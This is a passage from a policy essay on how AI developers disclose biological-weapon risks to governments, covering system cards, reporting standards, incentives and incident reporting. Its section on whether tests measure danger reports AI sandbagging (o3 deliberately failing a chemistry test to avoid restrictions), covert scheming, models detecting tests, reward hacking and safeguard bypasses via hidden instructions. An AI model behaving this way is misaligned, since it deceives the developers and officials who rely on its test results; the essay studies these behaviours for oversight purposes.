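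The government also has no standing channel for sharing intelligence about biological threats with AI developers. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the council that had let government and critical industries hold confidential discussions, and by early 2026 it was working on a replacement. A developer that doesn't know what officials are worried about may not recognise the importance of a suspicious conversation. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest a "fusion cell" within CAISI, where AI specialists would work beside staff from the health, energy and defence departments and the intelligence agencies. The cell would also give developers a single office to call.

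There are good reasons to limit who can read a full report. It might name the model, describe the questions that produced dangerous answers and explain how the testers got past its safeguards. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could use the report as a guide. The danger lasts longer than with a software flaw, because the model may still have the capability after the developer has blocked the original questions.

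A report should be written as two documents, a short notice and a technical annex. The notice can give the hazard, the likely user, the testers' confidence, whether anyone is known to be misusing the model, and what the recipient should do. A state epidemiologist or hospital planner needs little more. The annex can hold the technical evidence for the few specialists who have to check the finding. The National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the secrets behind them.

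Readers of a short notice can't judge the evidence for themselves and have to trust whoever wrote it, so at least one government specialist should read the annex before the notice goes out. In an emergency, officials could send the notice before that review, marked as unconfirmed, and correct it later.

### Telling other governments

An attacker can use a model from one country to cause an outbreak in another, and the outbreak can then spread to the first. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A month earlier, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had recommended talks with China on the dangers of AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to past dialogues on nuclear terrorism.

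A channel for incidents between the American and Chinese governments would be most useful after something had gone wrong. If Chinese investigators found that an attacker had used an American company's model, they could ask for the company's records, and American investigators could likewise ask for a Chinese company's. Each government could also assure the other that it had not caused a suspicious outbreak, which would matter a great deal if people were dying and the cause was unknown.

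Capability findings are harder to share, because telling a rival that your country's newest model can help design weapons also tells it which model to steal. Each government would probably share such a finding only when the danger to itself outweighed the advantage of staying silent. A finding about an open model with weak safeguards might meet that test, since anyone could already download the model and neither government would be giving away a secret. The two governments could start with those models, using short notices that leave out the method.

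Experience with disease reporting gives some reason for caution. International health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, but nobody can enforce this. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe China's delayed reporting of Covid-19 as a predictable result of that weakness. They also credit China's disease control agency with sharing the virus's genome through a scientific database on 10 January 2020, within 48 hours of obtaining the first sequences, which helped other countries develop tests and vaccines. Scientists had an established place to send that information and were recognized for sending it. An AI channel between two governments would work better if technical staff on each side already knew whom to call and what they were allowed to say.

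## How reliable developers' disclosures have been

A government that acts on a developer's report depends on four conditions. The developer must disclose something, include any results that would change a reader's mind, and use tests that measure the real danger, and someone independent should confirm its conclusion. The leading companies have improved at publishing, but the other three conditions are often not met.

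Nearly all the evidence comes from public documents. The reports that companies send to the European AI Office may be fuller, but outsiders can't check that. The public documents are still a reasonable guide, since they are probably based on much of the same testing as those reports.

### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short system card about three weeks later. A fuller version is dated 27 June, three months after the model became available. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit, but Google said it was keeping them.

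xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. In the meantime, a health official could not have learned from the company's documents whether anyone had tested the model for help with biological weapons.

Google and xAI later became more punctual. Google published safety documents with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1 the same month. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so delays like the two companies' earlier ones could now lead to a penalty.

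The quality of what companies publish still varies widely. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. For information sharing, they gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- and xAI a D. For risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities, they gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ and xAI a D-. The institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about release, so its model could cross a threshold without anything happening as a result. Mistral came last overall, although it has signed the European code.

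These grades are expert opinions, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The index is more useful for its descriptions of what each company has published than for small differences between grades.

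### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The complaint concerned cyberattacks, but the same part of the law covers biology. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's published framework calls for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

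OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an interpretation it had given in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

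The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the complaint has so far produced no public decision.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but a regulator can enforce little if a company can write a rule, interpret it and announce the interpretation when it releases the model. OpenAI's biological threshold uses similarly flexible language, such as "meaningful" help for a novice. SB 53 requires companies to publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, so it matters whether a clarification in a system card counts as a change. The Attorney General could reduce such disputes by asking companies to clarify ambiguous wording before a model comes near the threshold.

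### What the published documents leave out

To judge whether a model's score of 60% on a biology test is worrying, a reader of its system card needs to know how experts score, whether the model's safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to get good answers from it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such information about chemical and biological tests. They developed its 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

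Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers assessed most of the tests independently, all three settled any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, and Google's met 5 of 19. One of OpenAI's tests met 11 of 20, and another met 8 of 22. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, so the typical report was probably worse.

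The omissions can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level with them on the other three. An official would probably be much more alarmed to read that the model matched or beat experts than that it did somewhat better than last year's model. The comparison with experts is imperfect, because they took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

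None of the three reports gave an example question, so readers could not tell, for instance, whether Anthropic's private questions about biological weapons required Claude Opus 4 to recall facts or to reason through a plan. No report fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, so a low score might mean that the model was weak or that the testers had not tried hard enough. None specified in advance what combination of results would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would weigh the results if they conflicted, as they did for Opus 4.

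Companies sometimes withhold such details for good reason, because a full description could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these developers show the details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. The public would then know that someone qualified had seen what was withheld.

Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, though GovAI's October 2026 review still found biological results too inconsistent to compare. STREAM applies only to question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology, and leaves out uplift trials, expert red-teaming, and radiological and nuclear risks. It assesses how well a company describes a test, so a company could meet every criterion with a test that was far too easy.

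A more basic omission is whether a company has promised to tell a government about a dangerous capability at all. The Winter 2025 edition of the index from the Future of Life Institute looked for such promises:

| Developer | Promise to notify a government |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will notify a relevant US government body if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2 |
| Google DeepMind | It "aims" to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
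| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | None found |

Anthropic's promise would have covered Claude Opus 4, which received ASL-3 protections before anyone had shown that it needed them. Google DeepMind's might not have covered a similar case, because a company that trusts its safeguards can regard the risk as mitigated. A government might still want to know about such a model, since safeguards can fail and other companies may soon have equally capable models. The Chinese companies in the index must by law report unlawful content and misuse, but those rules were written to address harmful information rather than weapons. Z.ai, one of these companies, said it had contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for specific hazards, such as biological ones.

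The July 2026 edition still recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. This commitment would matter most to the US federal government, which has no law requiring such notice.

Broader studies of transparency have found similar gaps, though they cover weapons less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to how people use the models. The average fell from 58 to 41. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the new average as 40 and advises caution about the drop, because the researchers changed the criteria and made them stricter. They also added four companies with low scores, including xAI with 14. Without those four, the average would have been just under 50, so adding them caused about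 half of the apparent fall.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, so the researchers compiled its report from public material. Its score therefore depends partly on what they could find.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security could receive one. A government worried about the theft of a model that can help with weapons therefore has a reason to ask for a private briefing.

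The two studies are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose that Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after they had finalised the scores, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. This is good practice in a field where researchers often move to companies they have studied.

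### Whether the tests measure the danger

A developer can report a test fully and honestly and still be wrong about the danger. In a June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests that leading companies had described publicly and found that models were quickly reaching top scores on the available question sets. They also argued that high scores were not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a weapon, because the tests leave out much of the practical difficulty. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave that argument some support.

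Besides exaggerating the danger, as this criticism suggests, test scores can hide an increase in it when the test has become too easy. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model only had to choose one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so the new model appeared no better at virology. SecureBio later gave both models the stricter version that it recommends, on which o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, about twice the experts' average.

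A biosecurity official who had read only OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed. But a finding of "no improvement" is reassuring only if the test could still have detected an improvement. The report isn't evidence of bad faith, because SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI had released it. OpenAI also said clearly that it had made a different test harder.

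A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research put models in artificial situations where hiding something would help them achieve a goal. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases, and in 0.4% after the researchers trained it not to. However, the trained model was also more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and models behaved better when they thought they were. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

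In one of these situations, o3 came across a document indicating that its developer would not deploy a model that did too well on chemistry questions. In some runs, it then deliberately answered questions incorrectly to keep its score down. This shows that a model could sabotage a chemistry test, but not that models usually do, because the researchers had designed the situation to provoke it. If a developer rules out a dangerous ability whenever a model scores below 50%, a model that could score 80% might deliberately score 45%, and the developer would then unknowingly send the government a false reassurance.

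Question sets on biology look like exams, so a capable model can probably detect that it is being tested. In most cases this should make little difference, because the model has no incentive to score badly. It is more likely to underperform deliberately if it has learned, during training or from documents it can read, that a high score leads to restrictions.

Later evidence suggests that models are recognising tests more often. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often commented that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this belief, its behaviour became somewhat worse. More recently, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, a news aggregator, relayed a report in The Decoder that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. These findings are mostly about how models behave. For chemical,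 biological, radiological and nuclear risk, a model that conceals what it knows is a greater concern than one that acts more politely in a test.

Testers can check whether a model is failing deliberately by reading its reasoning, comparing its scores with those of similar models, or training a copy on similar questions to see whether its score rises suspiciously quickly. They can also disguise a test as ordinary work. A developer that tells a government it has ruled out a dangerous ability should say which of these checks it carried out, and the STREAM criteria could include them.

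Models can also get scores that are too high. In "reward hacking", a model exploits a flaw in how a task is marked and gets credit without doing the work. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the testing company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where this was possible. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did it 0.8% of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. These were not weapons tests, but a developer that automatically marked a long biology task could overestimate a model's ability for the same reason. An expert should therefore read at least some of the answers.

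### Who confirms a developer's conclusion

SecureBio corrected the impression that o3 had made no progress. It could do so because it had written the test and the model was already available. Before a release, outside testers depend on the developer for access and often have little time.

In the few public cases, outside testers have usually agreed with the developer's overall judgement or wanted more caution. SecureBio's view of ChatGPT agent matched OpenAI's virology results. Some outside experts thought Claude Opus 4 was a bigger advance than its scores on Anthropic's questions about biological weapons suggested. After reviewing the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR asked for new tests.

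Outsiders have disagreed with developers more clearly about safeguards. A company can report that its filters block nearly all dangerous requests, and testers, such as those at UK AISI, may then find a way past them within hours. A report on a model's biological risk is therefore more reliable when it gives the risk both with and without safeguards, as the European code requires.

These cases may give too favourable a picture. Companies choose which outsiders to invite, and the companies that allow outside testing probably have the least to hide. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI for strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment, but also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Few outsiders can see both a company's raw results and the reasoning behind its final decision.

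Gray Swan tries to avoid one common conflict of interest by paying for its public tests itself and keeping control over its conclusions. Its tracker covers 17 measures, and the company also tests models' protections against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan has developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it also assesses. It has still published poor results for Nvidia, whose models were among the worst for reward hacking. Testers had a 94.3% chance of compromising an Nvidia model in one set of attacks, which hid harmful instructions in material the model had to read.

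Governments can also check a company's findings before a wide release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government could therefore check OpenAI's claims, but the public can't tell whether officials examined the model's biological capabilities or agreed with the company's results.

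### Reasons to understate, exaggerate or keep quiet

Companies usually finish their risk assessments just before releasing a model, when an alarming result is most disruptive. Such a result can delay the release, require new safeguards that annoy customers, or limit access to vetted users. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams often write a report together under intense time pressure, so some errors will be unintentional. But that pressure also makes staff more likely to check a reassuring result less carefully than a worrying one.

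Companies in other industries have concealed unfavourable results. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust during them. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. McCaslin and colleagues cite both cases as a reason to set reporting standards early, but they don't accuse any AI company of similar fraud. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect tests, an AI model might learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

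A company could also lose money by being candid with a government. Within days of Claude Fable 5's public release in June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Hiscott and colleagues trace the restrictions to concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. The government may have been right to intervene, and there is no public evidence that any company reported less afterwards. But a developer deciding how to describe its next model's biological abilities will remember that a model in the news for its dangerous abilities was withdrawn within about a week.

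Companies might be more honest about how dangerous their models are if admitting it had milder consequences. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. This is bad for safety, but it also means that a company loses less by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff have less reason to argue that the model falls just short. A government can then learn more about the model from such an admission, but less about what the company will do to protect the public.

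Some critics think companies exaggerate the risks of their models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has called warnings of extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argued that large companies use them to win regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. Calling a model dangerous can also impress investors, since it implies that the model is capable. Mensch also has a commercial interest, because Mistral is one of those smaller rivals.

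The theory that companies exaggerate risks to look impressive is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biology. A company can sell hacking ability to customers who want to find flaws in their own systems, but few customers will pay for help with weapons. When Anthropic added biological filters to Claude Fable 5, it made its main public model less useful to legitimate biologists. A company that only wanted to look impressive could have found a way that did less damage to its product. Exaggeration would still do harm, because officials who spent money responding to several false warnings might ignore a real one.

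Penalties meant to deter lying can also discourage companies from disclosing problems. If a regulator fines only the companies that report problems, others will learn to look less hard or to write less down. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies in its template for reporting serious incidents, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates to 4 November 2025. According to act legal, the template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage companies to report incidents, although they could still be fined if the facts in a report revealed a breach of the law.

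In some industries, one body collects safety reports and another punishes violations. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. The main design decisions it identifies include whether reports go to a regulator, whether they are anonymous, and whether they cover near misses. For AI, penalties would do the most good if they applied to companies that conceal or lie about results, but not to those that report promptly and turn out to be wrong.

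Developers have also published findings against their own interest, which is the best evidence against the suspicion that they hide whatever is inconvenient. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons. OpenAI helped publish the evidence that o3 would deliberately fail a chemistry test. Amazon reported that one of its models had exceeded its threshold for radiological weapons before release.

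I would give this evidence real weight, but discount it somewhat because the companies tend to announce a danger together with a remedy. Amazon reported its result alongside a retrained model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had safeguards ready when they announced their precautionary ratings. The real test of candour is whether a company discloses a danger it cannot fix without giving up a profitable product. Anthropic came closest when it said that a determined state would still have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Most of the examples also come from a few companies with relatively good grades, so a government can learn little from them about the others.

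### How American laboratories report accidents

The United States already requires reports from laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, a laboratory must notify the government immediately when it discovers a theft, a loss or a release. It then has seven days to submit a written report. A release includes an event that exposes a worker, even if the worker never becomes ill.

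This low threshold brings in many more reports. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) counted 727 reports to the CDC between 2004 and 2010, of which only 11 involved an infection caught in a laboratory. If the law had required reports only after someone was harmed, as SB 53 does for most AI incidents, officials would have missed about 98% of these events.

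Laboratories also have less room for interpretation than AI developers when deciding what to report. A laboratory can check whether a vial is missing, and a worker usually knows about a spill. Whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help depends on the test, the baseline and the judgement of the people who run the test. An AI rule could leave developers less room for interpretation by requiring reports of recorded events, such as a successful universal jailbreak of a biological filter.

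Laboratories in the programme have to register and undergo inspections as well as file reports, and officials can suspend their work. Even so, in 2006 Texas A&M University failed to report that a researcher had become infected. A watchdog group uncovered the case the following year by requesting the university's records. The CDC suspended the university's research on these pathogens and toxins, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

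A watchdog could not expose an AI developer in the same way, because the developers are private companies and California exempts their filings from its public records law. If a developer withheld a biological finding, an employee with legal protection or an auditor with access to the original test results would be most likely to reveal it.
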